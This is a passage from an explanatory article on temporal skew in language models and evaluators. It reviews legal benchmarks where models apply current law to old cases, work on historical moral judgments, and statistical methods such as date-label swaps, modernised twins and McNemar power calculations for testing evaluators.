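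Some states try to keep this information from employers. Since 2021, Connecticut has barred most employers from asking for graduation dates on an initial application. But without the date, a screener can't tell whether an SAT score of 600 is from 1990 or 1996. An employer who needs the score can avoid this conflict by asking applicants for the converted score, which has the right value and reveals nothing about their age.

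## Judging past events by the rules of their own time

Court cases are unusually good material for testing temporal skew because legal systems have rules about which era's law governs a dispute. A judge reading a 1990 contract can use these rules, whereas a recruiter reading a 1990 SAT score has to work out which scale it belongs to. If a court applied a statute from 1995 and a model applies its 2021 replacement, the model is wrong, and evaluators don't have to agree on what score the old contract deserved.

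### A guarantee signed in 2016

Suppose that in 2016 a woman in China promises a bank that she will repay her brother's loan if he doesn't. The contract leaves open whether the bank has to pursue the brother first. He stops paying, and the bank sues her. The court decides the case in 2023, after a new Civil Code replaced most of China's earlier civil statutes on 1 January 2021.

The Security Law of 1995 made a guarantor in her position jointly liable, so the bank could demand the money from her straight away. Under the Civil Code, the bank normally has to exhaust its remedies against the borrower before it can turn to her.

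The court should apply the 1995 law. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a new law generally doesn't change the legal effect of what people did before it came into force. The bank relied on a directly enforceable guarantee when it made the loan, and applying the new rule would remove its right to enforce the guarantee directly. The answer doesn't depend on the year of the judgment or the year in which someone asks a model about the case.

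*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a guarantee that has these three dates. Finding the right law can take more than checking a date, because China's Supreme People's Court allows exceptions. The Civil Code can govern earlier events if it better protects the parties' lawful rights, or if the old law had no rule on the point. The sister could try to use the first exception, but the bank would lose whatever she gained. If people signed a contract before 2021 and kept performing it afterwards, the Code governs disputes about the later performance. A model therefore has to identify which event counts before it can use that event's date.

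### How TALD-Bench works

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, TALD-Bench, from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments dated 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the old statutes in half of them and the Civil Code in the other half. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and must name the legal provisions that apply. The provisions the court cited count as the correct answer. Two researchers with legal training checked about 1% of the judgments to make sure the software had extracted the text properly, but they didn't check whether the courts had chosen the right law.

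For each provision $i$, let $y_i$ be the version that the court applied and $\hat{y}_i$ the version that the model names, with −1 for a provision that the court or the model leaves out. The score for a case is

$$\text{TALD}(\hat{\mathbf{y}};\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i \neq -1)}{\left|\{i : y_i \neq -1 \ \text{or}\ \hat{y}_i \neq -1\}\right|}$$

The score is the number of provisions that the model names in the right version, divided by the number that the court or the model used. Suppose the court relied on three old provisions. The model finds all three but gives two of them in their Civil Code version, and it adds a fourth, irrelevant provision. Its score is 1/4. Even with every version right, it would have scored 3/4, which helps to explain why no model comes near 1 even on new cases.

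### New law applied to old cases

Running nine models on the whole collection would have been expensive, so Huang and colleagues drew 100 cases of each kind at random and repeated this four times. The table gives each model's average score in its reasoning mode, with effort set to high or maximum where available.

| Model | New law governs | Old law governs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 |
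| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 |

All nine models scored above 0.70 when new law governed and below 0.25 when old law did. The standard errors are 0.03 or less, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. LegalOne-8B, a model trained specifically on legal material, did no better than the general models.

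Huang and colleagues sorted the errors by direction to check whether old cases were simply harder, for example because their facts were more tangled. Each miss in a case that required three provisions counted as a third of an error, so that long judgments didn't dominate the totals. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of these weighted errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. At most 14% came from the opposite mistake, applying an old statute where the Code governed. In the remaining errors, the model missed the relevant law in both versions. If old cases were simply harder, most of their errors should have been of this last kind.

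In the guarantee case, a typical model would therefore give the sister clear, well-organised but wrong advice, leading her to expect the bank to pursue her brother first.

### What the models knew about the old law

Huang and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models didn't know the earlier statutes. They showed the models 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Civil Code or the law before it. Under the old Succession Law, for instance, if a child of the deceased had already died, that child's descendants inherited in the child's place. The Civil Code extends this to the children of a brother or sister who has already died. The nine models scored 0.88 to 1.00, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

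Another 16 questions described a type of situation and asked whether old or new law applied to it. Every model scored above 0.80, and several reached about 0.90. These figures are rough, since each question accounts for about 0.06 of the score.

Both quizzes were easier than the real task. The quoted provisions came from areas where the Code had made major changes, so the two versions were easy to tell apart. More importantly, every question listed the old and the new law as options, so the model did not have to recall unprompted that there were two, as it would when reading about a bank loan from 2016.

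*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark of Chinese law, suggests that models know less than the first benchmark indicated. It gave models the name of a statute and a date and asked which version was in force. GPT-5.4 answered 60% of 452 questions correctly without reasoning and 59% with it. The best model scored 61%. Models did much better when the question supplied the version and asked only whether it was in force on a given date. GPT-5.4 answered 67% of those correctly without reasoning and 91% with it.

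Some of these failures may be careless labelling. When models named a version incorrectly, they most often gave the right statute with the wrong version label, and GPT-5.4 mostly left the label out. Still, these models clearly find it easier to recognise a version than to recall one. Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures on old cases. That is convincing for the Civil Code, probably the best-known change in modern Chinese private law, but would be less safe to assume for a minor statute with six amendments.

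### Reasoning effort and reminders

Longer reasoning seldom helped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on old cases at every effort setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.131 and 0.146. Reasoning lowered the scores of two of the Qwen models. Qwen3-30B scored 0.292 without it, the best old-law result of any model in the main comparison, and 0.020 with it. GPT-5.4 was the clearest exception, rising from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort.

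Huang and colleagues then tried two reminders. The short one told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the period in which laws have effect, and retroactivity. The longer one added a summary of non-retroactivity and its exceptions. Neither stated which law governed the case. These are scores on old-law cases:

| Model and setting | No reminder | Short reminder | Longer reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
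| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | 0.131 | 0.503 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 0.196 | 0.472 | 0.486 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

For most of the reasoning models, one general instruction closed a good part of the gap. This is the best evidence that they had the necessary knowledge and weren't using it. Claude Opus 4.6 is puzzling because it did well on the quizzes but improved only to about 0.1 with the short reminder. Models that answered without reasoning gained little, and Qwen3-30B without reasoning fell from 0.292 to 0.164 with the longer reminder. A reminder to consider dates probably offers limited help to a model that answers immediately.

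When given a reminder, models that do well on general reasoning tests also tended to do better on old cases. The rank correlation between performance on old cases and scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 0.19 without a reminder to 0.70 with the short reminder and 0.76 with the longer one. These correlations are only a rough indication because they come from ten model settings, several of which are the same model with and without reasoning.

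Huang and colleagues also looked at what happened inside the written reasoning of four open models. At words related to the choice of law, such as the name of a statute, they measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token and higher when several tokens are plausible. Both reminders raised it in all four models. For Qwen3-30B, the longer reminder raised entropy from 0.315 to 0.462 and the score on old cases from 0.020 to 0.450. This may mean that the model settles on the Civil Code too quickly by default and that the reminder makes it consider the alternative. But a prompt that discusses old and new law also makes both names more likely in the output, which could raise entropy whether or not the model weighs them against each other.

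The larger weakness is that Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on old-law cases. If the word "retroactivity" prompts a model to cite old statutes regardless of the facts, its score on old-law cases would rise exactly as in the table, but its score on new-law cases would fall by an unknown amount. Running the same prompts on new-law cases would have settled this.

### Is the newest law a sensible default?

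The models' tendency to default to the Civil Code has some justification. A lawyer who knew only that a Chinese court was about to decide a contract dispute should guess that the Code applies, and that guess becomes more reliable each year as courts finish with older disputes. TALD-Bench doesn't reward this default because Huang and colleagues deliberately collected equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases. The study doesn't report the true share of old-law cases in 2022 to 2024.

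That share makes a great difference to a model's overall result. If it is $p$, the expected score is

$$(1-p)\times\text{score on new cases} + p\times\text{score on old cases}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort scores 0.49 on the balanced test, but it would score 0.81 if only one case in twenty fell under old law. A firm whose cases are mostly recent might hardly notice the problem.

Results for newer models suggest that the trade-off between old and new cases is real. Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families without reminders, and every configuration still did better on new cases. GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort had the best old-law score, 0.410, and scored 0.682 on new cases. Without reasoning, the same model scored 0.124 on old cases and 0.788 on new ones. Reasoning therefore raised its score by 0.286 on old cases and lowered it by 0.106 on new ones, so it improves the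 overall score only if old cases make up more than about 27% of the total. Claude Opus 5.5 had similar scores, about 0.3 on old cases and 0.7 on new ones. The progress since Claude Opus 4.6 may thus come partly from a weaker preference for new law and partly from a better ability to tell old cases from new ones.

The defence of the default has a serious flaw, though. Base rates are for situations in which nothing better is available, and court records normally give the dates of the events. Suppose that old law governs one case in ten. Suppose also that all the important events predate 2021 in half of the old-law cases, but in only 1% of the new-law cases, where one of the exceptions applies. For a case with only early events,

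$$P(\text{old law} \mid \text{early events}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.85$$

The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones lead to the same conclusion. Someone who first expects the Civil Code to apply should change their mind on reading that the guarantee dates from 2016. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.014, which means it almost never made this change.

The errors are also concentrated among particular people. A model with high average accuracy could still give the wrong law to nearly everyone with an old contract.

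The prompt's wording may partly explain the models' errors. In translation, it asks which provisions should apply "if you encounter the following legal case", which could be read as asking how present law would treat such facts. The reminders remove that ambiguity, so some of the improvement they produced may come from a clearer question. Still, a careful lawyer would have asked which law was meant or mentioned both.

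The study does not establish what causes the preference. A shortage of text is not an obvious cause, since some of the old statutes had been in force for decades.

### Superseded statutes in Germany

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) studied the same problem in German law and found weaker signs of a preference for recent material. Its 312 questions are about statutes that had changed. An AI model drafted the questions and answers, and legal experts discarded more than half of the drafts. For 197 of the questions, the correct answer depends on a version of the statute that is no longer in force.

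One of these questions concerns a driver whom the police stop on 3 March 2017 on suspicion of drunk driving. An officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful because the police gained the power to do this in such cases, which they still have, only on 24 August 2017. In another question, an auditor signs off faulty accounts in March 2020 and the client loses €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies the current cap will award the full €1.2 million.

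The table shows how often each model's conclusion got full marks on the 113 questions that depend on a single old provision. In the last column, the system identified the date in the question and gave the model only provisions that were in force on that date, chosen from the statute's table of contents.

| Model | No outside sources (%) | Web search (%) | Statutes filtered by date (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
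| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |

The first column makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The prompt told them to answer only from the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient, but in that condition it included no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions, which was arguably correct given its instructions.

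But some correct conclusions were luck, since many of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Claude Opus 4.5 got full marks for applying the right version in only 15% of cases. Another language model marked the answers, but its scores correlated closely (0.85) with those of a legal expert who independently scored 192 of them.

Prior and colleagues tested for recency bias by splitting the questions at October 2014, the midpoint of the questions' date range. Scores averaged 0.04 to 0.06 higher for the more recent half, but the difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. They attribute the web search result to search systems that favour newer pages and so return the current statute. They call the evidence for recency bias "mixed".

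This doesn't contradict TALD-Bench, which compares old law with the law in force now. Both halves of the German set require superseded law, so the split shows only whether the law of 2008 is harder for a model than the law of 2018. A model that always applied the current statute would fail both halves equally and show no recency bias by this measure. The German study can't reveal a gap like the Chinese one because it has no matching questions in which the current version is correct and the models had seen it in training.

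Web search improved Claude Opus 4.5's answers considerably, barely changed GPT-5.2's, and helped least with the oldest law. Filtering by date worked better than web search for all three models. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, so the benefit came from supplying the right version of the law and not just from supplying statutes.

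### Precedents from earlier centuries

In common-law countries, much of the law consists of earlier court decisions, and a court changes it by overruling one of them. When the US Supreme Court overrules a precedent, courts normally apply the new rule to every case still open, including cases about events that happened before the decision. A model that had learned to always apply old law to old events would get these cases wrong.

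Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested something more basic, namely whether a model can read a decision and find the precedent it overruled. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, with decisions from 1810 onwards. The model got the full text of the later decision, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and had to name every case that it overruled. The percentages of correct answers depend on when the Court issued the later decision:

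| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 54 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 72 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 25 | 39 |

Two weaker models got almost nothing right in any period. The other three all did worse on older decisions, but the earliest group is very small. GPT-5 got 6 of 17 cases right in that group (35%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 59%), still well below its 82% on modern decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 75% to 65% could easily be due to chance.

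One of the odder mistakes involved *Garland v. Washington* (1914), in which the Court overruled a decision from 1896. The answer named *Miles v. Graham* as the overruled case, but the Court did not decide that case until 1925. Yet when Zhang and colleagues asked directly whether an earlier case had overruled a later one, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered no every time. These models can apply the order of dates when the question is about dates, but a model searching a long opinion may not check its answer against them.

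Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on modern legal texts parse nineteenth-century opinions poorly. That is plausible for GPT-5, but they didn't test it against other explanations. Early opinions cite cases in different formats, their digital texts may contain more scanning errors, and judges may have been less explicit about what they were overruling. This failure also differs from the one in the Chinese cases, where a model interpreted the facts correctly but applied the wrong era's rule. The model in this study had trouble parsing the document itself, as with the old prose and scanned pages discussed earlier.

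An older study found that the most recent cases can be difficult too. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models to answer factual questions from memory about randomly chosen federal cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion or whether the court had affirmed the decision below. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. These rates are now out of date, but the pattern over time is still informative. Among Supreme Court cases, errors were most common on the oldest and newest, and least common on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice.

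A steady preference for recent material would not produce that curve. The Warren Court decided some of the most discussed cases in American history, on school segregation and the rights of suspects, and people had written about them for more than half a century. New cases had not yet attracted much commentary when the models' training ended. Dahl and colleagues also found that errors fell sharply for the most heavily cited tenth of Supreme Court cases. The amount written about a case may matter more than its age. This is one reason to compare famous old cases with obscure new ones before attributing an error to age.

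### Historical figures and present morals

Courts have a principle for choosing which era's law to apply, but moral judgments of people from the past have no equivalent. No published study appears to have tested directly whether language models judge historical figures by present morals.

The closest experiment concerns practices instead of people. Yakura and colleagues asked Talkie-1930, the model trained on text from before 1931, and GPT-5.5 for moral verdicts on 12 subjects from long-running opinion surveys. The models gave opposing verdicts on ten. Talkie-1930 called striking a misbehaving child "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful". The surveys asked about contested matters, so the models would presumably have agreed more about theft or perjury. The models also differ in size and in many ways other than the date of their training text. Even so, it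 would be surprising if a current model set aside present values whenever the subject was someone from 1900.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. Models from the United States answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably. These results show that "present morals" vary with the model and the language of the question. The study left out anyone born before 1850 or dead before 1920, so it can't show how models treat the more distant past.

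There is a good case that a model should apply present morals to past events. Thomas Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. Virginia's laws allowed this, but that did not lessen their suffering. "The standard of the time" also tends to mean the standard of whoever held power, which leaves out what enslaved people in 1800 thought of slavery. Jefferson himself called it a "moral depravity". The law also limits how far people can be judged by the rules they lived under. After reunification, German courts convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to flee, and rejected the defence that East German law had permitted the shootings.

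The case against judging the past by present values starts from the difference between a wrong act and a blameworthy person. A doctor who told parents in 1965 to lay babies on their fronts gave harmful advice but was not at fault. Moral ignorance may excuse less than medical ignorance, but a person's education and the risks of dissent still seem relevant to blame. Present values are also less neutral than they feel. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) argues that fairness and equality seem uncontroversial today because of the particular conflicts through which they won acceptance. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) adds that the average moral opinion of a period, which is roughly what a model learns from a large body of text, isn't correct just because most people hold it. Later generations may condemn things that a model of 2026 treats as normal. And a model that condemns everyone before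 1900 for their views on women would group John Stuart Mill, who argued in Parliament in 1867 for women's right to vote, with the men who voted against him.

Both sides can be right if whether an act was wrong is judged separately from how much a person is to blame for it. Slavery was wrong in 1800, but a particular person's blame for it depends partly on what that person knew and could have done. A single score for "moral character" would hide that distinction, much as a single score for "appropriate language" does with old documents.

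The second judgment requires some grasp of the period's own standards, and asking a model to apply them may not be enough. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes current models that speak as Victorians as using old phrases while keeping modern assumptions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting alone didn't produce convincing period writing, though the best reasoning models in the newer Chronologic test did much better.

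Old text can supply part of the missing evidence about past moral views. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) tracked the moral associations of words decade by decade and found that those of slavery dropped around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. But printed text mostly preserves the opinions of people who could get published. A model that used it to reconstruct the morals of 1800 would learn a lot about the views of slaveholders but very little about those of the people they enslaved.

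## How to test an evaluator for temporal skew and reduce it

An organisation can test an evaluator for temporal skew without knowing anything about its training data. The test requires pairs of matched items, a defensible right answer for each item, and enough pairs to distinguish bias from random variation.

Suppose a history society has letters from 1780 to 2020 and wants a model to pick the ones that give the fullest account of local events. The year of a letter doesn't matter to that question, and neither does its spelling. The society could run the test like this:

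1. Write down the question and the standard that answers it. "Which letter gives the fuller account?" has the same standard for every year, while "Did this doctor give competent advice?" needs the medical knowledge of the doctor's time. Put the standard in the rubric.
2. Build matched items that differ in one thing, such as a date label, the wording or the era of a grade. Include a few items, such as two bus timetables, where the newer date should win. Otherwise an evaluator that ignores every date will get a perfect result.
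3. Measure the noise floor. Send each prompt twice unchanged, then add labels that carry no information, such as "from folder K" and "from folder M", and swap those.
4. Run every pair with the date labels both ways round and with the texts in both positions, which makes four prompts per pair.
5. Analyse the results pair by pair. Four prompts about the same two letters are one observation, not four.
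6. Report each era separately, with the number of verdicts that moved in each direction.

The third step matters because many models receive the current date in a hidden part of the prompt, so the prompt can change without the tester's knowledge. *The Date You Didn't Set* varied that date for six open models on four benchmarks, and moving it by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. For two random dates between 2024 and 2026, the median was 6.6%. Average accuracy moved by only about 2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. None of the eleven evaluation tools the researchers examined fixes the date by default.

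A tester who runs one labelling on Monday and the other on Tuesday changes both the label and the hidden date. If the model runs on the tester's own computer, the tester can fix the hidden date and record it. With a commercial model, the tester can send the two versions minutes apart, in random order.

Reporting results by era prevents opposite errors from cancelling out. If an evaluator were too harsh on letters from the 1790s and too generous to those from the 1950s, a single average for "old letters" could show no skew. Testing more eras also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the five eras would be tested at the 1% level.

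### Controls for a label swap

The label swap is the easiest test to run because the texts stay the same. The folder labels from step 3 are its most important control. If swapping folder labels changes 15% of verdicts and swapping dates changes 17%, most of the changes in the date swap have nothing to do with dates.

If the evaluator gives scores, it also helps to test a version with no date label. For example, if a letter gets 7.0 without a label, 7.1 with "2025" and 6.4 with "1950" (invented figures), the old date lowers the score by 0.6 points and the new one raises it by only 0.1. Swapping the dates alone would show only the 0.7-point gap between them, not how much each date contributes.

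The labels should be bare years, because phrases such as "a long time ago" add a hint of their own. The tester should also remove texts that contradict a label, such as a letter labeled 1950 that mentions email.

### Old texts and their modernised twins

A label swap can't detect a penalty for old wording, because it leaves the wording unchanged. To detect that penalty, the tester rewrites each old text in present-day language, keeping the content the same, and gives the evaluator both versions without dates. The society's question is about content, so both versions should get the same verdict. If the question were which letter visitors would find easier to read, the evaluator would be right to prefer the modernised version.

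The difficulty is that a rewrite can improve a text as well as modernise it. Here is an invented sentence from 1790 with two possible twins:

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | I must shew you the accompts, which are in a very ill state, the clerk having neglected them these three months. |
| Close twin | I must show you the accounts, which are in a very bad state, the clerk having neglected them for the past three months. |
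| Free twin | I need to show you the accounts. They are in chaos because the clerk has ignored them for three months. |

The freely modernized version splits the sentence, adds "because" and changes "a very ill state" to "chaos". An evaluator that prefers it may be rewarding clearer and livelier writing rather than newer language.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in tests of reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. The researchers asked GPT-4o to change one feature of film reviews and leave everything else alone, but it also corrected typos. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, and the score rose to −5.6, as if the reward model strongly penalized opening vowels. The researchers then had GPT-4o revise the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. The score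 stayed at −5.6, so the whole gain came from the corrected typos.

Their solution is to compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite. For old texts, this gives

$$\text{effect of modern wording} = s(\text{modern rewrite}) - s(\text{rewrite back into old language})$$

Both versions have been through the rewriting model, so any polish it adds should cancel out. In a test where typos became increasingly common in reviews that began with a vowel, this method correctly kept finding almost no effect of the opening vowel, while comparing the originals with single rewrites gave an increasingly wrong answer.

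The cancellation assumes that the model makes the same unrequested changes in both directions and that those changes affect the score equally whatever the wording. The first assumption is doubtful for old prose, because a model rewriting text into the English of 1790 has to imitate it. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* found that a specially trained model's imitations of period prose fooled an automated judge but not human readers. If the imitation is worse than real old prose, the formula will exaggerate the penalty for old wording.

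Two other checks don't rely on imitation. The tester can give the rewriting model letters from 2020 with the same instruction to put them into modern language. These letters are already modern, so any rise in their scores measures the effect of polish. A person can also make close twins by changing only the spelling and the obsolete words. If the evaluator scores the free twins much higher than the originals but the close twins about the same, the cause is probably sentence structure or better writing rather than old spelling or vocabulary.

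#### Checking that the content survived

Automatic similarity measures are a poor check on whether a twin has kept its content. According to *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), many common measures can't distinguish a change of style from a mistake in content, so their scores fall as the style changes more. A tester who kept only the most similar twins would throw out the most thoroughly modernised ones.

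Likelihood and meaning need separate measurements. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) found that models could have high perplexity on historical Italian and still preserve its meaning well, as measured by converting texts to lists of numbers and comparing them. A drop in perplexity from the original to the twin confirms that the wording has become more familiar. A high similarity score suggests that the subject is the same, but someone still has to read at least a sample, because the score may hardly change if the rewrite loses a "not".

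*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) did this for passages of historical Dutch that language models had put into modern Dutch and English. The researchers translated a random sample back by hand and found no systematic errors. But they accepted paraphrases and required fluency, so a modern version that improved on a clumsy original would have passed. That suited their study of copyright. In a test of temporal skew, whoever compares the versions should also look for added links between sentences, stronger verbs and better order.

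### Crossing old wording with a new date

The wording and the date may also affect each other. A crossed design tests this by giving the evaluator each letter in four versions, the original and its twin, each with an old date and a new one. These average scores out of 10 are invented:

| | Dated 1850 | Dated 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old wording | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Modern wording | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The main effect of the wording is the difference between the averages of the two rows, and the main effect of the date is the difference between the averages of the two columns:

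$$\text{wording} = \frac{6.5+7.4}{2} - \frac{6.0+5.7}{2} = 1.1 \qquad \text{date} = \frac{5.7+7.4}{2} - \frac{6.0+6.5}{2} = 0.3$$

The interaction is the effect of the new date on modern wording minus its effect on old wording:

$$\text{interaction} = (7.4-6.5) - (5.7-6.0) = 1.2$$

The date's average effect of 0.3 is misleading on its own, because a new date raises the score of modern wording by 0.9 and lowers that of old wording by 0.3. The old letters may do slightly better with an old date because it explains the spelling. Human readers might also be suspicious of a letter dated 2020 that contains "shew", so part of the interaction may be reasonable. A tester who swapped labels only on modern texts would see only the 0.9 and might wrongly conclude that an old date lowers the score of every old document.

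In practice, old letters come with old dates and modern letters with modern dates. The gap between those two cells is 7.4 − 6.0 = 1.4. This gap always equals the sum of the two main effects, which here are 1.1 for wording and 0.3 for date, so most of it comes from the wording. The society would need a third column with no date to find out what hiding the dates would do.

The wording effect still includes any polish that rewriting added to the twins, so the checks on rewriting apply too. The interaction is harder to measure than a main effect. If the random errors in the four cells are independent and equally large, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many letters.

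### Credentials with an official conversion

For old credentials, an official conversion table supplies the right answer. Take the applicant with 600 in SAT verbal from 1990, which converts to 670 on the scale introduced in 1995, and a rival with 640 from 1996. If the job depends on this score, the older applicant should win. The tester can present the older score in three ways:

- "600, taken in 1990"
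- "670 on the post-1995 scale, taken in 1990"
- "670 on the post-1995 scale", with no year

An evaluator that chooses wrongly only in the first version has misread the scale. If it also fails the second but passes the third, the year itself is counting against the applicant. If it fails all three, something else is causing the error, perhaps another line of the résumé. The test also needs some pairs in which the newer applicant is stronger and some in which the two are equal.

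Generated résumés need checking by hand. Castleman and colleagues reviewed 80 of their pairs and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that changed in the summary but not in the rest of the résumé. They also dropped pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters, because those edits tended to be trivial. The corrections changed each model's share of correct choices by at most 3 percentage points.

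### Cases with an earlier rule

Changes in the law make good test items because moving the date can reverse the right answer. Prior and colleagues describe a German tenant who objects to a landlord's notice by email on 20 February 2025. The objection is valid because the law has accepted email since 1 January 2025. Before then it required a signed letter, so the same email would have been invalid in February 2024.

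A tester can give the evaluator a student's answer that the objection was valid, once with the date 2024 and once with 2025. The answer deserves a low mark for 2024 and a high one for 2025. An evaluator that always applies the present rule will mark the 2024 version too high, and one that always applies the earlier rule will mark the 2025 version too low. Testing with only one date would miss one of these errors.

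A question can show which version of a law the evaluator applied only if the two versions give different results. Legal experts rejected some of the questions drafted for Prior and colleagues because the result was the same under both. For larger sets of questions, a published concordance between old and new rules serves as a conversion table. Huang and colleagues used a volume that compares all 1,260 articles of China's Civil Code with earlier law.

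The evaluator should also have to name the rule it applied. Without outside sources, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the German questions about law that changed after its training cutoff, but its reasoning wasn't fully correct on any of them.

### How many pairs a test needs

Pairs whose verdict stays the same when the labels swap say nothing about which date the evaluator favours. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the verdicts that changed. If $x$ of them went to whichever text had the newer label and $y$ to whichever had the older one, then

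$$z = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{x+y}}$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Let $f$ be the share of all pairs whose verdict changes and $d$ the net shift, $(x-y)/n$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power) at the 5% level, the number of pairs should be about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{f} + 0.84\sqrt{f-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

With 20% of verdicts changing and a net shift of 5 points, this is

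$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.20} + 0.84\sqrt{0.1975}\right)^2}{0.0025} \approx 630$$

A study with 100 pairs would probably miss this bias. On average, about 20 verdicts would change, 12 or 13 in favor of the newer label and 7 or 8 in favor of the older one. That gives a $z$ of about 1.1 and only about a 20% chance of a significant result. Reaching 80% power with 100 pairs would require a net shift of about 12 points.

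| Verdicts that change (%) | Net shift (points) | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 310 |
| 20 | 5 | 630 |
| 40 | 5 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 10 | 155 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,740 |

Halving the number of random changes halves the number of pairs needed, so it makes sense to reduce the noise before collecting more texts. Repeating each prompt and taking the majority verdict helps reduce it. But running 100 pairs ten times isn't equivalent to testing 1,000 pairs, because the results still depend on the same 200 texts. A tester who wants separate results for five eras needs the full number of pairs for each era, and more if they use the stricter 1% significance level.

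Published work on other biases has used samples of this size. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden influences on seven models that screened job, loan and university applications. It used McNemar's test on 766 to 2,500 cases for each attribute, and the biases it found in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 points. Few organisations have that many old letters, so most can realistically rule out only a large bias.

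### Using period-trained models to test the cause

Even a convincing penalty for old wording doesn't show that recent training text is responsible. For that, researchers need evaluators that differ in their training text. They could give the same old texts and modernised twins to a modern model and a period-trained one, and compare how often each prefers the twin:

$$\text{effect of training} = P_{\text{modern}}(\text{twin}) - P_{\text{period}}(\text{twin})$$

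If models favour the wording most common in their training data, the modern model should tend to choose the twins, and the period-trained model should tend to choose the originals. If both choose the twins equally often, the twins may simply be better written. The comparison therefore also helps separate a preference for familiar wording from a preference for better writing.

Luo and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on a different task, the HellaSwag benchmark, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They removed questions on modern topics, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the rest to fit a setting before 1800.

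| Model | Modern wording (%) | Old wording (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| GPT-1900, a period-trained model | 32.3 | 36.0 |

After the rewrites, the two modern models got worse and the period-trained one improved. This supports the idea that familiar language makes a task easier, but it isn't direct evidence about verdicts, because the models were choosing continuations, not judging quality. The rewrites changed the setting as well as the wording, and another period-trained model, Talkie-1930, showed no significant change.

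#### What would spoil the comparison

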